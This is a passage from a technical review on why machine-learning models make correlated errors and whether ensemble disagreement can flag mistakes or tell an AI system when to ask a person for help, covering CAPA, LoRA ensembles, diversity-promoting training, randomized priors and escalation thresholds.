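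Models from different companies may still share an origin. On Helm, one Google model and one model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. On Hugging Face, shared architecture may also partly reflect shared checkpoints, since many open models are fine-tuned versions of others.

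Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned language models from several developers on one small set of financial news. Errors were correlated more widely among these models than among the image classifiers tested in the same paper. The paper attributes this to the transformer architecture that the language models share. However, the image classifiers ranged from logistic regression to convolutional networks, so the paper compared a fairly uniform group with a very mixed one.

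### Adjusting for agreement by chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question, it is the sum over the options of one model's probability times the other's. Chance agreement is what one would expect from two unrelated models that are each as accurate as the real ones. If the real models give the correct option average probabilities of m₁ and m₂, and each question has k options, it is

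m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA is 0 for models that agree only as much as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 for models that always give the same answer with certainty. Suppose two models answer four-option questions with complete confidence and agree on 85% of them. If both are 90% accurate, chance agreement is about 81% and CAPA is 0.20. If both are 60% accurate, chance agreement is about 41% and CAPA is 0.74.

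Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on both question sets, and it rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of one set. A different measure, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

They also tested whether a different architecture makes models less alike, using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The developer of the Falcon models had released 7-billion-parameter models of both kinds. The table gives CAPA for pairs of similarly accurate models. Instruction-tuned models have been trained further to follow users' requests, while base models have not.

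| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The researchers suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base models support this, since the two Falcon models, a transformer and a Mamba model, were more alike than any pair from different developers. But the instruction-tuned models don't, because the Falcon transformer was more like Llama and Mistral than like Falcon's Mamba model. In all four cases, the Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was. This effect is larger than the researchers' conclusion implies, although it comes from a single developer's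 models.

Similarity can also distort the evaluation of an ensemble if another model grades its answers. In one of their experiments, judge models decided whether free-text answers were correct without seeing the reference answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, a Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

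### Forecasts of real events

Multiple-choice questions have only a few possible wrong answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, instead asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. These errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models.

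Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and nearly certain. Removing them only raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would miss answers that only one or two models had seen.

A bigger problem is that both errors contain the same outcome, so they correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half of the events happen and two forecasters independently pick random numbers between 40% and 60%. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, while each set of forecasts has a variance of only 0.0033. The correlation between their errors is therefore

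0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0033) ≈ 0.99

These forecasters share no knowledge, yet their errors are more correlated than the language models' errors. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, for whom earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is useful only if both figures were calculated by treating the outcomes in the same way.

The website's human crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so about half of the models' error was avoidable. A rough correction uses the crowd's forecasts in place of the true probabilities and removes their share of the variance, which leaves correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63. This assumes that the crowd's errors are unrelated to how the models differ from the crowd, which is false if the models had seen some of the answers.

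The remaining correlation could arise more because the models lacked the same information than because they reasoned badly in the same ways. The models received only each question's title and background, while the crowd could follow the news. All three models did overestimate, on average, how likely events were.

If 0.77 did measure shared error, averaging the three models would reduce error variance only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent models. Spiro's figure is 1.3.

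### Why do the errors converge?

Spiro lists three possible causes of the convergence: overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer architecture. His data cannot separate their effects. Overlapping text is a plausible cause because developers all draw heavily on the public internet, but none of these studies varied the text while holding everything else fixed. Biggs and colleagues came closer with small models, which disagreed more after further training on different kinds of text.

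Some evidence suggests that similar post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, makes models' errors more similar. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, and they suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. The two groups contained different sets of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it is consistent with the higher similarity of the instruction-tuned transformers in the table above.

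A wrong answer key can also make models' errors look alike, because two models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. This will happen more often with more accurate models.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose a test has four options per question and an answer key that is wrong on 5% of questions. Suppose also that two models make independent errors, and that each model chooses at random among the other three options when it doesn't choose the truly correct one.

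| True accuracy of both models | Same answer when both are marked wrong | CAPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 37% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.28 |

Without the faulty key, the models would agree 33% of the time when both were wrong, and CAPA would be 0 at every level of accuracy. A small share of mislabeled questions could therefore produce a trend like the one both groups of researchers found. The share of mislabeled questions in their data is unknown, so we can't tell whether it did.

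Plausible wrong answers could have a similar effect. If one option follows from a common misreading, models with quite different training may all choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that accurate models may choose those more often.

Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their trend. They sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly and found similar CAPA at every level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. Mislabeled questions should be concentrated among the hardest, so this is some evidence that they aren't the main cause of the trend. But they averaged over models of all abilities, which could hide an effect limited to the best models. A more direct test would be to have people check the questions on which accurate models give the same "wrong" answer, then recalculate the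 trend.

These causes have different consequences for an ensemble. If the answer key is wrong, the members' agreement is justified, but if they all chose the same tempting wrong option or learned the same falsehood, their agreement hides a real error.

### When one member is much worse

A developer who wants a diverse ensemble may have to accept some weaker members. These members can disagree with the others just because they make more mistakes, and averaging in their predictions can make the ensemble less accurate than its best member.

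Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired their ResNet-50 with much better image models as well:

| Partner | Partner's accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the pair (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MPL | 90.24 | 88.97 |
| ViT-G/14 | 88.93 | 88.40 |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.31 | 87.48 |

All three pairs did worse than the ResNet-50's partner alone. Only one of the ResNet-50 and MPL was right on 17.4% of images, about twice the rate for two ResNet-50s, but in roughly nine out of ten of those cases it was MPL. When only one of the ResNet-50 and ALIGN was right, it was each model about half of the time.

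Under squared loss, one can calculate how much worse a member can be before it does harm. Let a be the better member's mean squared error and b the worse member's. The pooled error is their average minus the disagreement, so an equal-weight pair beats its better member only if

disagreement > (b − a)/2

Suppose two ensemble members have mean squared errors of 1 and 4, and their errors are independent with a mean of zero. Their disagreement is then 1.25, which is less than the 1.5 required for pooling to improve on the better member, and the pooled error is 1.25 instead of 1. With independent errors, the weaker member helps as long as its squared error is less than three times the better member's. If the two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the weaker member's squared error can be only about 23% larger.

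Giving the better member more weight can help. In the independent example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the pooled error to 0.8. But if the correlation between the errors is above √(a/b), which is 0.5 here, the best weighting gives the weaker member no positive weight. A developer needs labeled data to choose the weights, and the right weights may change under distribution shift.

Weak members can still be useful if they are different enough. A version of CLIP with 63% accuracy raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 pair to about 78%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started from a model with 82.9% accuracy, added only members below 77.5%, and reached 86.7%. The most useful additions had different training objectives, data or both. The researchers also adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy before averaging, since an overconfident weak member could otherwise outweigh a better one.

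Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each used a language model to rank job applicants. The companies hired better-suited people, as judged by human ratings, when they used the latest model from each of five developers than when they used models chosen at random from a set of 20. The latest models had more correlated errors, but their higher accuracy more than made up for this.

Someone might also use disagreement between models to flag errors. If MPL made the final predictions and the ResNet-50 served only as a check, the ResNet-50 would get about nine of MPL's correct predictions wrong for each MPL mistake it got right. Most warnings from these cases would be false alarms.

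## How much can be gained with only one pretrained checkpoint?

A developer with only one checkpoint can still make its fine-tuned copies disagree more. StarSSE and sub-network extraction, both described earlier, do this. Other methods vary the fine-tuning, reward differences between the copies during training, or add randomness.

Extra disagreement is easy to create and often useless. Adding independent random noise with a variance of 1 to every member's predictions raises disagreement by about 1 on every input, whether the ensemble is right or wrong, and makes every member less accurate. Extra disagreement helps find errors only if it appears mostly on inputs that the ensemble gets wrong. Few papers on these methods test this directly. Most report accuracy, calibration or how well disagreement separates familiar from unfamiliar data.

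### Ensembles of small adapters

In a LoRA ensemble, all members share the fixed pretrained weights, and each has its own small adapter. The developer stores one large network and the adapters instead of several large networks.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement among small add-ons of this kind tracks error. Its classifiers first predict readable concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then use those concepts to choose a label. Five heads on one frozen language model each predict the concepts. The heads differ in settings such as adapter rank and dropout strength.

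The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the heads' disagreement about a text and whether the final label was wrong. They compared it with the correlations for dropout and for an ensemble of five separately trained models. The table gives the results for DistilBERT, the smallest language model they used.

| Texts | Correlation, dropout | Correlation, five models | Correlation, five heads | Accuracy, five models (%) | Accuracy, five heads (%) |
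| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.251 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Posts labeled by emotion | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.089 | 48.2 | 45.3 |
| Posts labeled by toxicity | 0.178 | 0.195 | 0.234 | 74.5 | 72.1 |

The heads' disagreement tracked errors best on all three data sets, although the heads were also two to three points less accurate than the five models. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are hard to interpret, because their maximum depends on the error rate e. If there are no ties, the correlation equals

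√12 × √(e(1 − e)) × (A − ½)

where A is the probability that a random wrong prediction has more disagreement than a random right one. On restaurant reviews, A is about 0.66 for the heads and 0.63 for the five models. On the emotion data, it is about 0.55 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. So varied heads on one frozen model seem to pass the test, but by a small margin.

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, report a much stronger relationship. The members of their ensemble are language models that propose candidates, such as molecules, and learn from the rewards that the candidates earn. A penalty limits how far each member moves from the original model. After this kind of training, one can read an estimate of the reward from a member's probabilities:

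implied reward of a = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + constant

Here π(a) is the member's probability of proposing candidate a, π₀(a) is the original model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. Disagreement is the variance of this implied reward across members.

The members share almost the whole network, but each has its own low-rank adapter on the output layer. Sixteen members therefore take only 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than one. To make the members differ, the algorithm gives each candidate a separate random weight for each member. The weights are whole numbers that average 1. For each member, about 37% of the candidates get a weight of zero and so have no effect on it.

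In *POETS*, Menet and his coauthors found a nearly perfect Pearson correlation between disagreement and squared error in molecule design. Gleave and Irving's best correlation for reward models was 0.36, but they correlated ranks. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, so a few very large errors can dominate it. If disagreement and error both start out large and shrink as the search goes on, the correlation can be high even if disagreement can't rank the candidates by error at any one stage. The result is encouraging, but a rank correlation within a single stage would be a better test.

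### What were the adapters compared with?

Many favorable results for LoRA ensembles come from comparisons with other ensembles that share a checkpoint. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Mühlematter and others reported in 2026 that LoRA ensembles had good diversity and calibration in classification, but compared them with fine-tuned models that shared a pretrained network. These results are consistent with the low spread of adapters relative to independent models, described earlier, because an adapter ensemble can match ordinary fine-tuning from one checkpoint and still lack most of the disagreement that separate pretraining would give.

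In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) saved even more compute with a snapshot ensemble, taking all the adapters from successive cycles of one training run. They used the ensemble to label every pixel in pictures of cauliflower and sweet pepper crops. In accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images, it was competitive with an ensemble of full networks saved in the same way, and it took much less storage. Adapters in the feed-forward layers mattered more than adapters in the attention layers, where developers of language models usually put them.

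The full networks also came from a single run, so this comparison shows how much is lost by using small adapters but not how much is lost by sharing a run. The other baselines, dropout and a method that estimates uncertainty from one network's features, can't show the loss from sharing a run either. *POETS* likewise compares its ensemble with four other search methods, including reinforcement learning with a single model, but not with independently trained models.

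### Models that other people have fine-tuned

Public fine-tuned models offer another source of variety. Different people usually fine-tune on different data, which can create much more disagreement, as described earlier.

*EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) uses this variety without any training. It takes an existing image generator built from four publicly available models, called "experts". The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Normally, it combines the experts' outputs. *EMoE* instead sends each prompt along four paths, which use different experts in the first expert layer but the same starting noise. It then measures how much the internal features vary among the paths after one step, so it can give a warning before the image is finished.

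The method was tested on English prompts and their Finnish translations. A random Finnish prompt caused more disagreement than a random English one about 74% of the time. The figure was 57% for DECU, an earlier uncertainty method for image generators, and 54% for the entropy of the weights given to the experts. The Finnish prompts also led to much worse images, which scored an average of 16.4 for how well they matched the text, compared with 31.4 for English.

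The disagreement was sensitive even to single words. Finnish prompts containing "pizza", which is the same word in English and Finnish, often led to better images than other Finnish prompts. About 47% of the "pizza" prompts fell in the quarter of prompts with the least disagreement.

Ranking ordinary English prompts was much harder. The researchers sorted 40,000 of them into four groups by disagreement. The average match was 31.58 in the group with the least disagreement and 31.22 in the group with the most. The order was right, but the 0.36-point difference was tiny compared with the 15 points between languages. Disagreement among these models can help detect a change of language, but it is of little use for predicting which English prompts will go wrong.

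Berry and colleagues also report that four checkpoints from one model family gave useful disagreement. They did not compare any of these ensembles with separately pretrained generators, which they estimate would cost about $600,000 each.

### Rewarding disagreement during training

Instead of relying on chance to make the members different, a developer can train them with an objective that rewards disagreement:

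average member loss − λ × disagreement

A positive λ pushes the members apart, and a negative λ pulls them together.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers with objectives of this kind. They measured disagreement in several ways, including the variance of the probabilities given to the true class and the mutual information. Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of very small networks, such as ResNet-8, but harmed ensembles of larger ones, such as ResNet-18, because the harm to individual members outweighed the benefit of the extra diversity. Discouraging disagreement among the larger networks usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

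According to the researchers, this happens because the reward does the most damage to confident, correct predictions, which are most of the predictions that large networks make. The table illustrates why with an invented example of two members, listing the probability that each assigns to the true class.

| Training image | Probabilities before | Probabilities after pushing apart | Pooled log loss before | Pooled log loss after |
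| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both members confident | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.999, 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Both members unsure | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When both members are unsure, one can move up as far as the other moves down, and the average stays the same. When both are already at 0.99, neither can move up much, so they can disagree only if one gets worse.

Those networks did not share a checkpoint. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a similar reward on language models that did, to see if it could restore the spread lost through shared training. They again copied a parent model late in its training. The parent continued as usual, while the copy trained to minimize

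copy's loss − 2λ × spread

where the spread for each piece of text is −log Σ √(p(y) q(y)), summed over all possible next bytes y, and p and q are the two models' probabilities. With λ = 1, the copy directly minimizes the pair's pooled loss.

The table gives results in bits per byte for models with 2.7 million parameters.

| Pair of models | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
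| Late copy, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late copy, λ = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| Late copy, λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Late copy, λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent models | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The strongest reward nearly tripled the spread but hardly changed the pooled loss. The best setting, λ = 0.5, closed only about 4% of the gap to the independent pair. At λ = 1, spread rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 across all four model sizes tested, but the members' higher loss canceled 93% to 106% of the increase. When the researchers averaged the probabilities directly instead of using the geometric mean, the reward made the pooled prediction worse at every size.

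Neither study tested whether the added disagreement marked errors, and there is reason to doubt that it did. The parent trained normally, so nearly all of the extra loss at λ = 1 must come from the copy. The new disagreements will often occur because the copy has become worse on inputs that the parent still handles well. A user who relies on the parent's predictions would then get more false alarms, as with the weak image model in the previous section.

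### Letting members specialize

Rewarding disagreement for its own sake may be the mistake. Another approach lets members differ only when this makes the training answers more likely. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, train several LoRA adapters on one frozen language model together. If pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the correct answer, the loss for that example is

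−(1/α) log[(p₁^α + … + pₙ^α)/n]

As α approaches 0, this becomes the members' average log loss, and the members train independently. At α = 1, it is the log loss of the averaged prediction. For values in between, each member's share of the training signal is its own pᵢ^α divided by the sum for all members. Suppose two adapters give the correct answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2:

| α | Share for the first adapter | Share for the second |
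| --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

Each example has more effect on the adapter that already handles it better, so the adapters come to specialize in different parts of the data. The method is meant for conflicting training data, such as examples that reward a model for being helpful and others that reward it for refusing.

This objective has an advantage over a plain reward for disagreement when the goal is to find errors. Suppose people split evenly between two summaries. If both adapters predict 50%, the loss is log 2. If one adapter gives the first summary a probability of 100% and the other gives the second 100%, the loss is (log 2)/α, which is higher for any α below 1. So on a single input, the objective doesn't reward adapters for disagreeing just because the labels are random. The paper's theory shows that differences between members can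 lower the loss when no single adapter can fit all the data, and an ordinary fine-tuned model might well be wrong on the inputs where members differ for this reason.

The gain should depend on how varied the data are. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' reward at λ = 1 also minimized a pooled loss, and it achieved almost nothing on ordinary web text. Specialists may help more when the fine-tuning dataset is small and contradictory. But they can reveal only conflicts that appear in the training data. If the shared model misrepresents an input and no label contradicts it, training does not push the adapters to differ on that input.

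*Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the average loss that encourages members to diverge. It also trains the members to keep a low loss when their weights change slightly, which often helps networks on new data. With LoRA, the method did better than its baselines on image classification with 1,000 labeled examples per task and on commonsense questions with Llama 2. This seems to contradict the results for diversity rewards, but the gains could come partly from training the members to tolerate small weight changes. Better predictions also don't show that the members disagree where they are wrong.

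### Choosing how much the members share

If both too little and too much diversity are harmful, being able to set the amount would help. Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, do this by changing which features the members use instead of pushing their predictions apart. All members share one network, but each multiplies every internal feature by its own number between 0 and 1. A temperature setting controls how much the members' features overlap. At low temperatures, each feature tends to belong to a single member, and at high temperatures nothing pushes the members to divide the features.

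The cosine similarity between the members' lists of numbers measures how much they share features, and it can be computed from the weights alone. With four features, the lists (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.22. If the members share two features, as with (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9), the similarity is 0.74. In the experiments, this similarity correlated strongly with how much pooling reduced the loss (the correlation had an absolute value of about 0.85).

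On CIFAR-100, an intermediate temperature gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration. The method can also turn a pretrained model into an ensemble with a short fine-tuning run, and these ensembles often matched ordinary deep ensembles.

These ensembles stayed calibrated on corrupted images, but disagreement between their members was less good at detecting images of an entirely new kind. Şuteu and Şerban explain that members of such an ensemble can only give different weights to the same features. A blurred photograph of a dog still activates features that the members weigh differently, but if no feature in the network responds to what is new about an image, reweighting the features can't reveal it.

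### Disagreeing where there are no labels

Rewarding members for disagreeing on labeled data pushes at least one of them away from a known answer. Two methods from 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, avoid this by training members to match the labels on labeled data and to disagree on unlabeled data. Abe and colleagues note that earlier methods for encouraging diversity helped mainly with small networks or when additional unlabeled data were available.

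Suppose that in the labeled data for a reward model, every accurate summary is long and every inaccurate one is short. A model could learn to reward either length or accuracy:

| Summary | Label | Model that rewards length | Model that rewards accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and accurate | Good | Good | Good |
| Short and inaccurate | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Long and inaccurate | None | Good | Bad |
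| Short and accurate | None | Bad | Good |

Both models fit the labels perfectly. Ordinary fine-tuning may produce the length model every time, if length is easier to learn.

D-BAT trains the models one after another. In a two-class problem, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second models give to the first class. The second model minimizes its ordinary loss on the labeled data plus a multiple of

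−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

on the unlabeled data. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models would choose different classes. If both probabilities are 0.9, the term is 1.71, and if the second model switches to 0.1, it falls to 0.20. When the first model has learned length, the second can reduce this term on the last two kinds of summary by learning accuracy.

DivDis trains several output heads at once on shared features. It minimizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabeled data, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. In an equal mixture of the four kinds of summary, a length head and an accuracy head meet this condition exactly, since they agree half the time. A head that always gave the same answer would also meet it, so DivDis adds a term that keeps each head's predicted class proportions realistic. The developer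 then uses a few new labels to choose the best head.

Both methods need unlabeled examples of the shifted data, so a developer who can't collect them in advance can't use either method. If every long summary in those examples is accurate and every short one is inaccurate, judging by length gives the same answers as judging by accuracy, and a member can disagree only by being wrong.

A shared checkpoint adds another limit, because neither method can easily find the accuracy model if the checkpoint's features don't represent accuracy. A member may instead disagree by relying on something irrelevant, such as punctuation. Forced disagreement shows that the labels allow more than one answer, but the first model's answer may already be right, so some of the new disagreement will fall on correct predictions.

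### Forced disagreement as an alarm

How hard it is to force a disagreement can also be informative. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses this difficulty to detect harmful shifts in tabular foundation models, which make predictions about tables of data. Such a model takes labeled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. It therefore uses one set of weights for every task, and retraining it to get a second member would take a great deal of compute.

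The method works on a batch of new, unlabeled rows:

1. It records the model's predictions for the batch.
2. It briefly fine-tunes the last part of the model to contradict those predictions while still giving the right answers on a separate set of familiar, labeled rows.
3. It measures the loss on the familiar rows. An unusually low loss triggers an alarm.

A low loss is normally good, but here it suggests that the new rows differ from the familiar ones. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, contradicting the predictions for one group also spoils the predictions for the other, and the loss on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can change its answers there without much effect on the familiar rows.

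To decide which losses are unusually low, the researchers run the same procedure on K familiar batches. If they raise an alarm when a new batch's loss falls within the lowest share α of those losses, the chance of a false alarm on another familiar batch is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With 99 batches and an α of 5%, this limit is 6%.

On 14 data sets, the method detected harmful shifts at least as well as the baselines, and it raised fewer false alarms when a shift left accuracy intact. But the false-alarm guarantee does not cover the main results, because the researchers used known shifted data to help choose the learning rate for each data set. Their proof that the loss falls under a shift also requires the shift to be very severe. None of the ten data sets they checked met this condition, although the conflict between the two goals behaved as the proof assumes on nine of them.

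This is good evidence that forced disagreement can indicate error, even with a single checkpoint. However, the alarm applies to a whole batch, so it can't identify which rows the model got wrong.

### Adding randomness by design

In the linear model of fine-tuning, disagreement comes from the random starting weights, and weight decay gradually removes it. Randomized prior functions, which Ian Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018, make this source of disagreement deliberate. Each member's prediction is the sum of two parts:

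trainable network + β × fixed random network

Each member has a different random network, which stays fixed. Training adjusts only the other part, which learns to cancel the random network on the training data but need not do so on inputs far from those data.

The linear model shows the effect exactly. Let the random network be v·φ(x), where each weight in v has mean zero and variance 1, and let the trainable weights start at zero. After training that fits the data exactly, the member predicts

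w*·φ(x) + βv·φ⊥(x)

where φ⊥(x) is again the part of the input's features that the training data did not cover. The variance among members is β²‖φ⊥(x)‖². A developer can therefore set the scale of disagreement directly, and weight decay on the trainable part does not wear it away. If β matches the typical size of the true weights, the variance equals the Bayesian one.

In the earlier flattery example, the two members scored a response at 2.5 and 1.3 when the true score was −1. Suppose β is 3 and the members' random weights for flattery are 1 and −0.8. Their scores become 5 and −0.4, so the gap grows from 1.2 to 5.4, which is large enough to show the model's high uncertainty about flattery.

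This remedy also depends on the checkpoint's features. If the checkpoint represents flattery as extra relevance, a random function of those features scores the two alike, so when training cancels the function's effect on relevance, it also cancels its effect on flattery. A random network that reads the original text could still score them differently, but the trainable part may then be unable to cancel that network's effect on familiar data. Suppose two training responses have identical features and the same true score, and a member's random network adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second. The trainable part must adjust both scores by the same amount, so the random difference remains and adds noise to the members' disagreement on examples whose answers are known.

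Osband and colleagues later generalized the idea in epistemic neural networks, whose predictions depend on a random index z as well as the input. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z identifies a member. The epinet, a version that needs less compute, adds a small network to a large one. The small network's inputs are z and the large network's features, and part of the small network is random and stays fixed. Training the small network does not change the large network's features, so an epinet can be added to an existing model.

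They also proposed testing such networks on several predictions at once. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a model doesn't know which. The model should give a 50% chance to heads on any one toss, and also to two heads in a row. For a fair coin, the chance of two heads in a row is 25%. Scoring joint predictions can therefore separate ignorance from randomness, which scoring one toss at a time cannot do. Such a test would show whether extra disagreement is only noise, as long as it includes inputs that the model doesn't understand.

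### Rescaling the disagreement that remains

The last option leaves the members unchanged and rescales their predictions. The method of Heiss and colleagues, mentioned earlier, uses two constants, c₁ and c₂. If fᵢ is member i's list of class scores before their conversion to probabilities, and f̄ is the members' average, the new scores are

[f̄ + c₂(fᵢ − f̄)]/c₁

A c₁ above 1 makes every member less confident, and a c₂ above 1 moves the members further from their average. The table shows an invented two-class case with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3. Each score in the table is the difference between the two classes' scores, and each probability is the average of the members' probabilities for the first class.

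| Input | Members' scores | Rescaled scores | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members nearly agree | 2.0, 2.2 | 1.8, 2.4 | 89% | 89% |
| Members disagree | 1, 3 | −1, 5 | 84% | 63% |
| Both members unsure | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2 | 77% | 77% |
| Both members confident | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 95% | 95% |

Rescaling barely changes the prediction where the members nearly agree and makes it much less confident where they disagree. Before rescaling, the least confident prediction is for the input on which both members are unsure, and afterward it is for the one on which they disagree. Rescaling by a constant can therefore improve a ranking by total uncertainty if disagreement had too little weight, although it leaves the ranking by disagreement unchanged. The usual method, a single correction to the pooled probabilities, can't reorder the inputs in this way.

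Heiss and colleagues tested this on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for six text classification tasks. It lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. An ensemble of five sometimes did better than ensembles of up to 50 with the usual correction. This makes it an easy first step for anyone who already has an ensemble of fine-tuned models and some labeled examples to set the constants.

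In the table's last row, the members agree exactly, so no value of c₂ changes their prediction. If the true class is the second one, both are confidently wrong. Raising c₁ would lower their confidence, but it would also lower it on every input where they are confidently right.

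## Can ensemble disagreement decide when an AI system should ask for help?

A system can act when its ensemble members disagree by less than some threshold, and ask a person for help otherwise. This rule works only if disagreement tends to be higher where the system would be wrong. The overall scale of the disagreement doesn't matter, because the threshold can be rescaled to match.

Under this rule, the system may interrupt a person about a situation it would have handled correctly, or it may act without asking for help and make a mistake.

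Developers usually set the threshold for asking for help by measuring disagreement in situations like those in training, then choosing a value that only a small share of them exceed. With 10,000 such situations and a target of asking in 1% of them, the threshold is about the 100th largest disagreement. This controls how often the system asks for help in familiar situations, but not how many mistakes it makes without asking. Developers need examples of mistakes to estimate that.

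The right threshold also depends on costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the choice as one between the cost of a wrong action, c_w, and the cost of a person's labor, c_ℓ. If p is the chance that the action is wrong and the person always answers correctly, asking is cheaper when

p > c_ℓ/c_w

If a mistake is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary request for help, the system should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. To apply this rule to an ensemble, the developer has to know how often mistakes occur at each level of disagreement.

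### An example with 1,000 situations

In an example with invented numbers, a system meets 1,000 situations and would make a dangerous mistake in 50 of them. In 30 of these, the ensemble members make different errors, so they usually disagree. In the other 20, they make the same error and agree as closely as they do in safe situations.

| Threshold | Different errors caught (of 30) | Shared errors caught (of 20) | Needless requests (of 950) | Total requests |
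| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 15 | 0 | 19 | 34 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 2 | 95 | 121 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 6 | 285 | 320 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 18 | 855 | 903 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.20 catches nine more of the different errors but adds 76 needless requests, which may be worthwhile. But catching 18 of the 20 shared errors requires asking for help in about 903 of the 1,000 situations, so for these errors the rule is no better than picking situations at random.

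This also means that at least 20 in 970 situations, or about 2.1%, are dangerous however closely the members agree. If a mistake is more than about 49 times as bad as a request for help, the system should ask every time, so measuring disagreement is pointless.

Suppose sharing a checkpoint turns ten of the different errors into shared ones. At a threshold of 0.20, the system would catch about 19 dangerous situations instead of 26. It would also ask for help 114 times instead of 121, so a developer who tracked only the number of requests might think the system had improved.

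### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, developed a theory of when an agent should ask for help. Their idealized agent has a large set of world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from its actions. It also has a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. The agent gives each world model a probability and updates it with experience. At each step, it does the following:

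1. It keeps the most probable world models until together they have more than a chosen share β of the probability.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst case, meaning the highest expected reward under whichever of these models is least favorable to the plan.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would expect to get in that world.
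4. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

The table shows the first two steps with invented expected rewards.

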